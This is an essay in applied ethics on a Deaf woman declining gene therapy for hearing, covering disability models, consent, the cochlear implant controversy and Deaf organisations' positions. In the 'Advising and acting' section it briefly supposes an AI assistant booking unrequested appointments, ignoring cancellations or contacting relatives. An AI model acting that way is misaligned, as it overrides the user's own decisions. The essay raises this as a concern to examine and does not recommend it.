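# Declining Enhancement: When a Refusal Looks Mistaken to an AI

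## The question and the terms it needs

People sometimes decline a medical or technical intervention that an adviser believes would improve their lives. Ethicists and lawyers disagree about what such a refusal shows, whether anyone can rightly call it a mistake, and what other people may do about it. Much of the argument concerns Deaf people and hearing. (The capital letter marks membership in a signing cultural community, as distinct from the audiological condition alone.) For decades the usual offer was a cochlear implant, an electronic device that a surgeon places in the inner ear to stimulate the hearing nerve. Since April 2026 there has also been a gene therapy for one inherited form of deafness. The adviser, who used to be a doctor or a relative, may now be an AI system, and it isn't obvious that the old rules for advisers carry over.

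### An invented case

Ruth is a fictional example, but there are real people in her position. She is 34, lives in the United States and has been deaf since birth because neither of her copies of the OTOF gene works. AABB's *FDA Approves First Gene Therapy for Genetic Hearing Loss* (2026) explains that this gene carries the instructions for otoferlin, a protein that the inner hair cells of the ear need to pass on sound signals. Ruth has never had an implant. She teaches at a school for deaf children, her husband is Deaf, and she uses sign language in nearly every part of her life.

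On April 23, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration approved lunsotogene parvec, sold as Otarmeni, which delivers a working copy of the OTOF gene to the cochlea in a single surgical dose. According to the manufacturer, Regeneron (2026), patients must have severe-to-profound hearing loss, variants in both copies of the gene confirmed by a molecular test, outer hair cells that still function, and no earlier cochlear implant in the same ear. The approval covers adults as well as children, and Ruth meets every condition.

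She asks her AI assistant to go through her audiologist's letter with her. After thinking about it for a few weeks, she declines the therapy. The assistant estimates that the therapy would benefit her. It may be right, but the trial population the company described included no adults (BioPharm International, 2026), so the estimate involves a good deal of extrapolation.

### Treatment, enhancement, improvement

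The therapy Ruth declined would not count as an enhancement in most of the ethical literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the standard usage, in which enhancements are biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what restoring or sustaining health requires. Whether a technique is an enhancement depends on how it is used. Ankle surgery is treatment for a cyclist who has injured her ankle and enhancement for one who wants an edge over her rivals. The distinction requires a standard of health, and a common one is normal function, meaning what people of similar age and sex can typically do. Hearing is well within that range, so the therapy is treatment for Ruth.

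Even so, the normal-function view fits Ruth's case a little awkwardly. People who hold it talk about *restoring* a capacity, but Ruth's genes mean she has never been able to hear. The therapy counts as treatment only because most other people can hear, and critics in disability studies object to that kind of comparison. The philosopher Anita Silvers wrote of medicine's "fatal attraction to normalizing". If interventions should go no further than normal function, one could ask whether engineers should build powered wheelchairs to stop at the distance where a walking person would tire. Hirsch (2025), in *Well-being and enhancement*, repeats a well-known puzzle about two equally short boys, one with a hormonal disorder and the other with genes for short stature. Growth hormone is treatment for the first and enhancement for the second, although their classmates bully them both for being short.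 The distinction between treatment and enhancement still matters in practice, since insurers and professional bodies use it to decide what they owe to patients.

Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane proposed a definition of enhancement that does not rely on normality. They distinguish functional enhancement, a gain in some capacity such as vision or memory, from human enhancement, a gain in how well a person's life goes. On their welfarist account, as Hirsch reports it, a human enhancement is any state of someone's biology or psychology that "increases the chance of leading a good life" in the relevant circumstances. The therapy therefore enhances Ruth's life if her expected well-being, given her marriage, her job and the town she lives in, is higher with it than without it. Duller hearing might be a human enhancement for someone who has to live with terrible noise, even though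 it is the loss of a capacity, while a higher IQ that did nothing for its owner's life would not be one.

So the therapy is an enhancement for Ruth on the welfarist account if the assistant is right about her, but that is a big assumption. Savulescu and Kahane (2011), in *Disability*, apply the same idea to disability, which they define as a stable trait that significantly lowers a person's well-being in her circumstances, not counting any harm from prejudice. They are inclined to think that deafness usually qualifies at present, because it cuts people off from music and voices and makes life harder in a world that relies on speech. But they allow that some adults have projects closely tied to being deaf and would face a painful transition to the hearing world. Ruth could be one of these adults, for whom, they write, "*hearing itself* would count as a kind of disability."

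This is why calling the therapy an improvement already takes a side. When HHS, the US health department, collected public reactions to the approval, Regeneron's president described "the gift of hearing", and several commentators spoke of a cure. Most of them had small children in mind. The director of Hands & Voices, an organisation that supports families of deaf children, instead asked for "balanced information and a range of options". Anyone who calls hearing a gift has decided that the recipient is better off with it, which is the only point in dispute in Ruth's case.

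Savulescu and Kahane regard the value judgement in their definitions as a strength. They argue that nobody can sensibly say "I know that X is a disability, but is it bad?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) takes the opposite view of ordinary speech, holding that people do not hear "harmless disability" as a contradiction. It also objects that defining disability as harmful settles whether it is harmful before anyone has investigated. Hirsch has a similar complaint about enhancement, which seems right for a case like Ruth's. If "enhancement" means whatever makes her life better, then the sentence "Ruth refused an enhancement" already assumes that her refusal was a mistake. It's safer to define enhancement as an intervention *meant* to improve a person's capacities or well-being, and to leave open whether it succeeds.

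### Where the disadvantage comes from

Someone who is sure that deafness disadvantages Ruth in some way may still wonder whether to change her ears or her surroundings. Savulescu and Kahane leave this open, saying that the choice should depend on cost, safety, ease and justice. Other writers have stronger views, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* sorts these views into models, which are general accounts of what disability is and why disabled people face disadvantages.

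According to the *medical model*, the limits on a disabled person's life come mainly from her body. Few people defend this view explicitly, but doctors and philosophers more often slip into it by forgetting how much the environment contributes. According to the *social model*, the limits come from how other people have arranged things. A British group, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, gave the classic statement in 1976: "it is society which disables physically impaired people." Its members distinguished *impairment*, a trait of the individual, from *disability*, the exclusion that society adds. Some of that exclusion is plain discrimination, as when an employer won't interview Ruth because she would need an interpreter. Some of it is mismatch without malice, as when a railway announces platform changes only over a loudspeaker.

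Critics of the strong social model reply that it understates what impairments do by themselves. Savulescu and Kahane give the example of a deaf person who fails to hear an approaching tiger. They concede that one could imagine a world with visual tiger warnings, but argue that by that reasoning every harm is a social construction. John Swain and Sally French, who proposed an *affirmative model* in 2000, reject the assumption, shared by both older models, that disability is basically a disadvantage in need of explaining. They see disability as a different way of living, with its own mix of good and bad.

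Preferring one model over another doesn't settle whether Ruth should have the therapy. Someone might blame society for most of her difficulties and still think that surgery is her quickest way out of them, because railways change slowly. Someone who locates the problem in her cochlea might still think the operation isn't worth it. The social model does support a complaint about fairness, though. If other people built the obstacle, it may be disrespectful of them to ask Ruth to have an operation so that they can leave it in place.

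### Three ways to be mistaken

When the assistant judges Ruth's refusal mistaken, it could mean any of three things, and they call for very different replies.

Ruth may have a fact wrong. For example, she might refuse because she assumes she could never pay, when Regeneron provides this therapy free to eligible American patients. Her assumption would be sensible, since epocrates' *FDA approves Otarmeni, the first gene therapy for congenital hearing loss* (2026) reports that gene therapies in the US have typically launched at list prices between about $850,000 and more than $4 million. The assistant should tell her about the free provision and also that some out-of-pocket costs may remain (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). Ruth might then change her mind, but if she still says no, money was not her only reason.

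Or she may have the facts right and choose a poor means to her own end. Suppose Ruth wants to wait ten years, see how other adults get on, and take the therapy then if the results are good. In the meantime, she plans to get cochlear implants in both ears to find out whether she likes sound. She knows the eligibility rules but hasn't worked out from them that an implant rules out the therapy in that ear, so her plan would remove the option she is waiting for. The assistant can point this out by appealing only to Ruth's own goal, without holding any opinion about whether hearing is worth having.

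Finally, the assistant may think Ruth's ends are wrong. In this case she knows the price and her plan isn't muddled, but she doesn't want to hear. Sound doesn't interest her, and she would rather spend the next year on her pupils than on learning what all the noises mean. The assistant thinks that a life with music and voices in it is richer and that she gives this too little weight. Knowing the price can't settle whether the assistant is right, because that depends partly on what makes a life go well. Philosophers have proposed pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, and a list of objective goods such as knowledge and deep relationships. Savulescu and Kahane point out that these theories mostly agree in practice, since close relationships and achievements count as good on all of them. This agreement doesn't help much with Ruth, who already has both.

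Real refusals mix these together. A person may say "I don't want to hear" when she means that she has heard bad things about the surgery. A lack of decent alternatives may also have shaped her goals, and philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Whoever judges the refusal can go wrong in all the same ways. An assistant that applied results from toddlers to a woman of 34, for example, could be making a factual error of its own.

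### Consent and capacity

Medicine already has rules that strongly protect a patient's refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the central one. Clinicians need *informed consent* before a substantial intervention on an adult who is able to decide. This means that they have told her the relevant facts, she understands them, and she agrees voluntarily. Without her consent they may not go ahead, even if every doctor recommends the procedure and she would benefit from it.

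A refusal does not have to meet the same standard. Imagine a man who refuses a safe, urgent operation that would prevent a moderate disability, only because he has misunderstood the medical facts, and there is no time to explain them. His decision is uninformed, so it's hard to call it autonomous, but current practice still forbids the staff to strap him down and operate. Some philosophers have defended forced care, a form of paternalism, in somewhat similar cases. Others conclude that a person's refusal of an intervention in their body counts even when they lack the information that valid consent would require. Ruth's case is easier because it isn't urgent. If she is refusing because of an imaginary four-million-dollar bill, people should tell her the real price, and they must not treat her while she still believes in the bill.

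One argument for giving a non-expert patient a veto over the experts is that patients are usually the best judges of their own good, so asking them protects them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent raises a difficulty for this argument that bears directly on Ruth's assistant. Patients may come to refuse interventions even when reliable algorithms or language models predict that people like them will be glad to have had them. If protection were the only reason for asking, a good enough prediction would weaken the case for asking. Appeals to autonomy, to trust or to a person's special relation to her own body don't depend on the patient being the better forecaster, but each has problems. Appeals to autonomy, for example, don't easily explain why the staff must respect the misinformed man's refusal.

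All of this assumes that the patient can decide. *Decision-making capacity* is the ability to make a particular medical decision, and a person can have it for one decision and lack it for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists four abilities that nearly all theorists include: communicating a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning with them. Ruth has all four. She signs her answer, can explain what the therapy does, knows that the letter concerns her own ears, and gives reasons. Checking for these abilities doesn't involve asking whether her ends are good, although some theorists want to add a test of whether a person is able to value things, or whether her values are authentically hers.

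In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires others to assume that an adult has capacity until someone establishes that she lacks it. Even an adviser who is convinced that her decision is unwise may not treat her as unable to make it "merely because" it is unwise. If Ruth were found to lack capacity, she still would not automatically have the operation. Someone else would decide for her, and would have to consider what she wants and how badly treatment can go when the patient won't cooperate.

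### Advising and acting

So far Ruth's assistant has only talked to her. An *advising AI* can affect a choice only through what it says to the person. It can explain, recommend, ask a question, or drop the subject. If the same assistant had access to her calendar, her email and the clinic's booking system, it would be an *acting AI*, which can change her situation itself. It could book a consultation she didn't ask for, fail to cancel one when she asked, or write to her sister. It couldn't operate, and a surgeon would still need her consent, but it could greatly affect the steps that lead to surgery.

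Talk can also influence people improperly. Ethicists debate how far doctors undermine a patient's consent when they put the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis to make the whole feel more hopeful. An assistant could slant a paragraph about music in the same way. Still, even after the most slanted advice, nothing happens until Ruth acts. Once the assistant has acted, she has to notice the change and then act to reverse it.

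## What Deaf people have declined, and why

The therapy Ruth is turning down is new, but Deaf people have been turning down treatments for deafness, mostly cochlear implants, for about four decades. Many of the arguments about gene therapy began as arguments about what implants could do and who should get them.

### What an implant gives

In a hearing ear, sound moves hair cells inside the cochlea, the coiled part of the inner ear, and these cells pass a signal to the hearing nerve. A cochlear implant bypasses damaged hair cells, according to ASHA's *Cochlear Implants*, a guide for American speech and hearing professionals. Lantos (2012) explains in *Ethics for the Pediatrician* that a microphone picks up sound and a processor selects and arranges it. A transmitter and receiver turn the result into electrical impulses, which electrodes deliver to different regions of the nerve. Each part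 of the cochlea handles its own range of pitches, so modern implants split sound into frequency bands and send low and high bands to different places. The recipient needs a long course of speech therapy to learn what the new signals mean.

A cochlear implant produces a sense of sound, but it doesn't repair the ear. Schott, Morgan and Schambach (2026), in *Sound effects*, write that implants do not match the quality of natural hearing. Users are deaf again when they take off the outside part, and the operation can destroy any natural hearing the ear still had.

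How much an implant helps someone depends heavily on when she became deaf. Adults who lost their hearing late have a big advantage because they remember what speech sounds like and can fill in some of what the implant leaves out. In 1995, a US National Institutes of Health panel concluded that implants improve communication for most adults with severe-to-profound deafness.

Deaf babies have no such memory. They do have young brains, but the first results in children were still poor. The researcher Karen Kirk described these results in a teleconference, transcribed in the CDC's *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention Ad Hoc Group* (2001). The first American children with implants were usually over five. They could pick up the rhythm of speech and some vowels, but they understood very little by listening alone.

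Devices have improved a lot since then, and surgeons operate much earlier. The American academy of ear, nose and throat surgeons, AAO-HNS (2020), considers implants appropriate for children over nine months old whom hearing aids haven't helped. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Preservation of Distortion Product Otoacoustic Emission After Cochlear Implantation in Children*, call the benefits of early implantation "well established". Individual results still vary. Lantos reviewed the follow-up studies and found that some children managed well in the hearing world, but more still needed special help or signed as well as spoke. Many of those children had older devices and later operations, so babies who get implants now will probably do better.

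An adult like Ruth, deaf from birth, has no memory of hearing speech and no longer has a young brain. An implant might let her notice a fire alarm or someone calling her name, but it would be much less likely to let her follow a conversation by ear. Her assistant could easily mislead her by quoting an average for adults, since one based largely on people who once heard is a poor guide to her likely results.

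Figures on how many people have implants also give only an upper limit on how many refuse them, and show little about why. The International Federation of Hard of Hearing People (IFHOH) cites a 2016 study by Sorkin and Buchman for the estimate that 5 to 10% of people in developed countries with severe-to-profound hearing loss in both ears get an implant. The federation supports implants and thinks this share is far too low. Some people without implants have never had a referral, some can't pay, and some get by with hearing aids. Many are older people who have never belonged to a signing community.

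### The dispute over implants in children

The history of deaf education helps explain the objections to the implant, which astonished many hearing people. For much of the early twentieth century, many schools for the deaf banned signing and taught children to speak and read lips, an approach called *oralism*. Lip-reading is a poor substitute for hearing. According to Lantos, only about 30 to 35% of English sounds are visible on the lips, and "queen" looks the same as "white". A 1964 report to the US Congress called oralism a "dismal failure". Alexander Graham Bell, oralism's best-known American champion, had also wanted to ban marriages between deaf people because he feared they would have deaf children. When surgeons began offering a device that required years of speech training, many Deaf people thought oralism had come back.

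On June 27, 1990, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a cochlear implant for children aged two to seventeen, after the manufacturer submitted results from 200 children. The National Association of the Deaf (NAD), an American organisation that Deaf leaders founded in 1880, set up a task force under Harlan Lane, a psychologist who became the implant's best-known critic. The task force submitted its paper on December 23, 1990, and the NAD's board approved it on February 2, 1991. Some later works date the paper to 1993, possibly because copies with that date circulated, including the one in Deaf-Info's *Cochlear Implants*.

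The National Association of the Deaf's *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991) deplored the FDA's decision as "unsound scientifically, procedurally, and ethically." It said that nobody had shown that implants helped children deafened early to learn English better or do better at school, and that nobody had studied what their lives would be like as adults. It complained that the FDA had formally consulted surgeons, speech scientists, manufacturers and parents but no organisations of deaf people. It also objected to invasive surgery on children for the sake of "putative life enhancement", and claimed, without giving a figure, that deaf adults overwhelmingly decline implants when they have the choice.

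In their most controversial argument, they described Deaf people as a linguistic and cultural minority. Most Americans, they wrote, would agree that society shouldn't alter a child's body to move her from a minority into the majority. They held that this would be wrong even if it spared her some of the burdens of minority life.

Lane later developed the scientific worry with co-authors Michael Grodin and Ben Bahan. Parents who concentrate on speech may put off sign language, and if the implant then works less well than hoped, the child may not be fluent in any language, a result researchers call *language deprivation*. Lane and Bahan concluded in 1998 that surgeons should treat childhood implants as experimental until long-term studies were complete. The Canadian Association of the Deaf still makes a version of this argument, holding that children with implants need sign language alongside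 spoken language.

The critics were largely right about the evidence in 1991, as Kirk's description of the early results confirms. They also had a point about consultation. More than 600 people attended the 1995 conference on implants at the National Institutes of Health, but the panel that wrote its conclusions had no representative from Deaf culture. But the critics' suspicion that implants would do very little for children deaf from an early age now looks wrong. The minority argument is harder to test because it never depended on how well the device worked.

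In 2000 the NAD replaced the paper with a much softer one, which the CDC transcript reproduces in full. The association now recognised parents' right to choose an implant and described the device as a tool for some forms of communication. It still said that an implant is not a cure, that success stories don't generalise to every child, and that doctors' expertise on the inner ear doesn't extend to "the inner lives of deaf children and adults." It also said that many people with implants sign and remain active in the Deaf community.

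Lantos gives two explanations for the change. I. King Jordan, a former president of Gallaudet University, attributed it to bad publicity and criticism from moderates in the deaf community. The other is that follow-up studies had begun to answer the critics' questions. Both could be true, and the NAD did not have to concede that deafness is a defect in either case.

### Sparrow's argument from culture

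In *Implants and ethnocide*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, who is hearing, tries to set out the minority argument in its most defensible form. He borrows the Babel fish from Douglas Adams's comic novels, where anyone who puts the small fish in their ear can understand every language. He imagines a minority whose members the authorities once jailed for speaking their own language. They are proud of their culture, but they find it harder than other people do to finish school or get work. Officials now offer to put a Babel fish in the ear of every baby in the community.

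The children would have better prospects, but fewer of them would use the minority language as adults or teach it to their own children. As the number of speakers fell, life within the community would offer less, giving the next generation still more reason to leave. After a few generations the culture might be gone, a result Sparrow calls *ethnocide*. He also finds the policy disrespectful, since one language became dominant by an accident of history, and he finds something disturbing about doctors altering children's bodies to serve a cultural goal.

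Sparrow acknowledges that Deaf children with implants differ from the children in this story in several ways. For example, implants work far less well than Babel fish, so a child may end up stuck between two cultures. That counts against implanting her, but the objection weakens as devices improve. Sparrow also notes that implants became less controversial partly because they were imperfect, since people who still needed to sign remained in the Deaf community. Better devices would therefore revive the controversy.

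Defenders of implants also point out that deafness is a malfunction of the ear, whereas speaking a minority language isn't a malfunction of anything. Sparrow asks why this should matter morally. If it matters because malfunctions reduce people's well-being or opportunities, then those losses are the real issue, and some Deaf people report no such loss. (Whether they are right is a large question of its own.)

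The biggest weakness in the analogy with forced assimilation is that about 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, so an implant brings most of them into their own family's culture. Sparrow accepts that the analogy fits fully only when the parents are Deaf. But he adds that giving every deaf child an implant might end Deaf culture, while hearing culture would survive if they all grew up signing.

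*Defending Deaf Culture* (Sparrow 2005) makes a strong case for implants by imagining a "bionic ear" that gives perfect hearing. Sparrow uses the philosopher Will Kymlicka's liberal view that a culture is valuable because it supports people's self-respect and gives them a range of lives to choose from. The hearing majority is much larger and offers more kinds of work, friendship and art. On this view, parents who refuse the bionic ear would be closing off lives that their child might have chosen. Sparrow writes that, if the gap in opportunities were large enough, refusing could even count as a form of child abuse.

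The liberal can add that a child with perfect hearing can still learn to sign. Sparrow doubts that this would give her the best of both worlds, partly because members of a minority sometimes define themselves by rejecting what the majority values. This reply seems weaker than the rest of his argument, because hearing children of Deaf parents can grow up with both languages. Some Deaf people dispute whether these children fully belong, but that doesn't show that the children have fewer good options than anyone else.

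Sparrow contrasts the liberal view with a communitarian one, which holds that people can judge an opportunity's value only by the standards of some culture. A Deaf mother may see little value in phone calls and choral music, and a hearing outsider has no neutral standard for correcting her. He concludes that parents should decide for their own children, and that Deaf parents may refuse even a perfect device. Since most parents of deaf children are hearing, he still expects Deaf culture to disappear in the long run.

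Nearly all of this concerns children, but Ruth is choosing only for herself. Sparrow argues that if a Deaf adult would refuse hearing because a Deaf life offers her more, she should also think that a deaf child is better off growing up Deaf. This doesn't seem to follow in Ruth's case, because some of her reasons concern her husband, her job and her 34 years of signing, and a baby has none of these. She could consistently refuse the therapy for herself and think that a deaf baby should have it.

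### A therapy that could change the argument

Gene therapy for OTOF deafness is closer to the Babel fish than any implant, because it makes the ear itself work. Audiologists measure hearing by the quietest sound a person can detect, in decibels. Schott and colleagues put normal hearing at 0 to 25 decibels, and the patients in the Otarmeni trial could not hear sounds quieter than about 90 decibels.

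The FDA based its approval of April 23, 2026 on a single trial without a control group, in 24 patients aged 10 months to 16 years. Of the 20 whose results the agency could evaluate, 80% had better hearing. The abstract of *DB-OTO Gene Therapy for Inherited Deafness*, the published report on the first 12 children, says that after 24 weeks nine had average thresholds of 70 decibels or better, a level Schott and colleagues describe as good enough to end the need for an implant. Six could hear soft speech without any device, and three had normal hearing.

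These are striking results for children who had been profoundly deaf. But the FDA granted accelerated approval, and the therapy may have to meet further conditions to stay on the market. The agency wants to know whether the gains last and improve speech development and quality of life. *Restoration, Not Bypass*, a July 2026 review of the therapy, leaves open whether patients will eventually need another dose. So Ruth's assistant has good evidence that most treated children can hear much quieter sounds than before, but much less evidence about how the therapy will affect their lives.

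There is even less evidence for adults like Ruth, whom the trial left out. The best data come from China, where researchers tested a different OTOF therapy in 42 people aged 10 months to 32 years. Mass General Brigham's *Hearing Restoration From Gene Therapy for Inherited Deafness Lasts Years* reports that about 90% of the participants gained hearing, and some still had it after two and a half years. Only three participants were adults. Two of them gained some hearing, though less than the younger participants did.

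Two out of three could occur by luck even if the therapy worked in only a small minority of adults. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to about 99%. An earlier Chinese trial had ten participants, the oldest nearly 24, and children aged five to eight benefited most, according to Live Science's *In a first, congenital deafness in teens and adults treated*. Ruth, at 34, is older than anyone in either trial.

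Schott and colleagues suggest that the cochlea stays intact into adulthood in people with OTOF deafness, so Ruth's ears may still be treatable. But the brain of someone who can detect a voice for the first time at 34 still has to learn to pick words out of it, and three adults are too few to show how often adults succeed.

No one has shown that the therapy would serve Ruth better than an implant, either. *Treating Hearing Loss*, a 2025 review, lists that comparison among the gaps in the evidence, and reports that hearing after OTOF gene therapy ranged from normal to severely impaired. Having an implant first would rule out the therapy in that ear, but Schott and colleagues report that patients can have an implant after gene therapy, so Ruth could still try both if she started with the therapy.

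Doctors have only just begun to use Otarmeni outside trials. WVBO-FM's *Children's Wisconsin first in nation to provide gene therapy* (2026) reports that Children's Wisconsin, a hospital in Milwaukee, treated the first two children in August 2026. The hospital was then one of five American centres ready to offer the therapy.

OTOF deafness affects about 50 newborns a year in the United States, far too few for this therapy alone to threaten Deaf culture. Variants in another gene, GJB2, are the most common genetic cause of deafness in North America and Europe. Gallaudet University's *Human Diversity & Our Shared Future* reports that the first child in a clinical trial of GJB2 gene therapy was treated in August 2026. French regulators have since authorised another trial, with first dosing planned for early 2027, according to The Hearing Review's *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval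 to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial* (2026). Success with OTOF doesn't guarantee success with GJB2, because GJB2 variants can cause cells in the ear to degenerate, which may leave doctors less time to intervene. But if these trials succeed, Sparrow's prediction about the survival of Deaf culture will become much more pressing.

### How Deaf organisations responded

On May 7, 2026, two weeks after the approval, the National Association of the Deaf published its principles on gene therapy, *Standing Our Ground*. The association accepts gene therapy for serious and life-threatening conditions but "firmly opposes its use to alter hearing status or eliminate Deaf identity." It compares the targeting of Deaf traits with historical eugenics. It wants governments and funders to spend their money on access, education and jobs instead, and it calls for Deaf leaders to take part in every phase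 of genetic research.

This is a much harder line than the NAD took on implants in 2000. Sparrow's point about the truce may explain part of the change. The NAD could accept the implant as a tool because its users were still deaf, but a successful gene therapy may leave no basis for such a compromise. In its new principles, the NAD calls informed choice "essential" but does not explain what should happen when a well-informed Deaf adult chooses the treatment it opposes.

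Gallaudet University in Washington, the world's only liberal arts university for deaf and hard of hearing students, answers that question more directly. The day after the approval, a group of its scholars wrote that some Deaf people might see the therapy as a meaningful option while others would feel "concern, or grief, or resistance", and that all of these responses were legitimate. The university's president announced its formal position on November 10 (Gallaudet University, *President Cordano Shares Gallaudet's Position on Gene Editing, Gene Therapy*, 2026). The university affirms the right of individuals and families to make informed choices, and asks that Deaf people be central to decisions about their future.

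Both organisations reject the idea that Deaf people need fixing, and both complain that families often hear only the medical side. They disagree about whether using the therapy is wrong in itself. Either would defend Ruth's refusal, but Gallaudet would be more accepting of a Deaf colleague of hers who wanted to hear.

Gallaudet also promotes the idea of *Deaf Gain*, which two of its professors, H-Dirksen Bauman and Joseph Murray, developed in response to the phrase "hearing loss". They point to what people gain from Deaf ways of living, such as sharper visual attention, signed languages, and buildings with clear sightlines that also suit hearing people. The idea usefully corrects the assumption that deafness is only an absence. It is less complete as an argument for refusing treatment, because Ruth would still know how to sign if she began to hear. She would have to think that hearing would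 displace some of these gains, or that they are enough without hearing.

Plenty of deaf people have wanted to hear. Campbell's *Selling the Cochlear Implant* (2005) reports that the French pioneers of electrical hearing did their work in 1957 after a deaf man begged them for some hearing. The National Deaf Life Museum's *Cochlear Implants* notes that deaf people generally welcome implants for those who lost their hearing later in life. Many hard of hearing people think access to implants is worth fighting for, and some students and staff at Gallaudet use them. In Britain, the National Deaf Children's Society's *Medical advancements in genetics and interventions to prevent or reduce hearing loss* (2024) welcomes research into such treatments and promises to support families whatever they choose.

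Some deaf people criticise refusal. The legal scholar Bonnie Poitras Tucker, who is deaf, has argued that once an effective implant exists, deafness becomes an "elective disability", and society owes less support to people who choose to stay deaf. If governments accepted that argument, Ruth might have to pay for her own interpreters, which would make declining the therapy much more expensive.

### Why people refuse

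Most of the published reasons for refusing come from organisations and philosophers, and a patient's own reasons may be different or simpler. Gallaudet is planning a national survey of Deaf people's views on gene therapy, which should help clarify individuals' reasons. For now, the published reasons fall into seven groups, which differ in how far new information could change them.

Some people decline a treatment because they doubt it will work well enough for someone like them. In 1991 this was a sound reason to refuse an implant for a child deaf from birth, but it is weaker now. It is still a strong reason for a 34-year-old considering gene therapy, though results from more adults could confirm or remove the doubt.

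**Surgical risk.** The FDA lists middle ear infection, nausea, dizziness and pain from the procedure as common side effects of the gene therapy Otarmeni. In the first 12 children, the only two serious adverse events were unrelated to the therapy. A more serious concern arose with cochlear implants in 2002, when one manufacturer withdrew its product after reports linking implants to meningitis. A cautious person could reasonably refuse an operation over even a small risk if she expected little benefit from it.

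Besides paying for the drug or device, a patient may have to travel to one of a handful of centres, take time off work, and spend months or years learning to listen. Lantos describes a study from Cleveland in which poor children were as likely as richer ones to get implants but had more complications and worse follow-up care, problems that free treatment wouldn't solve.

**Mistrust.** Gallaudet describes the history behind this mistrust. In 1880, educators from several countries voted to remove signing from deaf schools, and the effects lasted nearly a century. About 30 American states passed sterilisation laws early in the twentieth century, and the Nazis sterilised thousands of Deaf people. Those responsible said each measure was for Deaf people's benefit. The university doesn't equate today's researchers with those of the past, but someone who knows this history may discount whatever a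 clinic tells her, even when it's true. More facts from the same clinic may not help much, but talking to a Deaf adult who has had the treatment might.

**Language and community.** Ruth already has a language that she uses at work, in arguments and in her marriage. Learning to make sense of sound would take months that she could spend on things she does well. Some people also worry about how their choice affects others. One adult's treatment hardly affects the size of the Deaf community, but she may still not want to join a movement that could shrink it.

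**Identity.** This concern is about who Ruth would be afterwards. Sparrow suggests that being deaf is an important condition of belonging to Deaf culture, and that hearing people who sign well remain partly outsiders. Many implant users have stayed active in the Deaf community, so she might find that nothing changed. No one yet knows whether Deaf people will see someone whose ears now work as one of them.

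**Objection to being treated as defective.** A deaf person may accept every number in the audiologist's letter and still refuse because the offer implies that she is defective. Campbell argues that medicine can reason in a circle, treating deafness as something that must be cured because it can be. Tom Humphries, the Deaf scholar who coined the word *audism* for prejudice in favour of hearing, described in his 1977 dissertation how he grew up proud of passing as a hearing person and looked down on people who signed. He expected hearing society to accept him in return, but it never did. It took him years among other deaf people to see being deaf as desirable. Better trial results would not answer an objection like his, though Ruth might give the therapy more consideration if a doctor could describe it without calling her broken.

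## Does a disability make a life worse?

Ruth could refuse the therapy because she resents how doctors talk about deafness, which has little to do with whether hearing would be good for her. Her assistant's estimate, however, is about her well-being, and it is correct only if she would be better off hearing. For a long time, most philosophers assumed that disability makes a life worse and thought this too obvious to argue for. They have offered much argument for it only in the past two decades.

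Some Deaf people see themselves as a cultural minority and would say that arguments about disability don't apply to them. Philosophers usually count deafness as a disability. Ruth faces the same question whether or not deafness is called a disability.

### What the Harm View claims

According to the *Harm View*, a disability is typically bad for the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "harm" here covers anything that lowers well-being, including the loss of a benefit. Deafness could therefore harm Ruth without ever causing her distress, because hearing would have given her something good.

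Someone who says deafness is bad could mean that it is *intrinsically* bad, directly lowering well-being whatever else is true of a person's life, or that it is *comparatively* bad, making a deaf person's life worse overall than it would have been if she could hear. The first claim is hard to believe, because being unable to hear would harm nobody if there were nothing worth hearing. The second is more plausible. The comparison includes everything deafness leads to, which in Ruth's case means the music she has missed, but also her marriage and her job.

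Defenders of the Harm View also differ over how often disability does harm, and how much. Some think it almost always makes a life worse, while others think only that it does so more often than not. An average can hide this difference. For example, two life-saving operations might do about the same harm on average, though the first leaves every patient with slightly stiff limbs, while the second leaves 2% of patients paralysed and in severe pain and does the rest no harm. A cautious patient could reasonably choose the first operation and a bolder one the second.

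Nearly everyone accepts that ableism, which is prejudice or discrimination against disabled people, makes many disabled people's lives worse. Philosophers disagree mostly about whether disability would still be harmful without it. Answering that requires imagining a society without ableism, and there are many possible ones. In one, every cinema captions its films, and in another, most hearing people also learn to sign at school. Ruth might do better in the second, but nobody can check. The encyclopedia suggests imagining a society that meets only the minimum that justice requires, which leaves less room for speculation.

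Ruth has to choose in the world as it is. If hearing would spare her some discrimination, that is a real benefit to her, even though it is unfair that she would need to hear to avoid it. But this benefit would not show that deafness itself is bad. An assistant that mentions it should make clear whether it is saying that hearing would spare Ruth discrimination or that deafness is bad in itself.

### Neutral, merely different, or different for different people

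On the *Neutrality View*, disability is neither good nor bad for people. It might have no effect on well-being, or its good and bad effects might cancel out. Several disability scholars accept that most disabilities are intrinsically neutral, but this is a weak claim, since hardly anything is bad in every possible circumstance. Few philosophers, if any, hold the much stronger claim that disability would usually leave people no better or worse off overall in a world without ableism.

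The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the *Mere Difference View*, on which a disability makes someone physically unusual but does not by itself make her worse off. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes (2016), who has limited mobility, says she would be at a disadvantage in running and lifting however society treated her. But she denies that such disadvantages reliably add up to a worse life. Critics often take her view to mean that disability has no disadvantages, a claim she complains nobody believes.

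In *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), Barnes separates *local* quality of life, which concerns one area of a life, from *overall* quality of life. A trait can make some areas worse and others better. Her example is Rebecca Atkinson, a writer who was slowly going blind and was inclined to refuse a possible cure. Atkinson said that her other senses grew as her sight failed, and that a blind life was different from a sighted one but "not lesser". Barnes compares disability with being gay, which can make life harder in many places, although plenty of gay people are glad to be gay.

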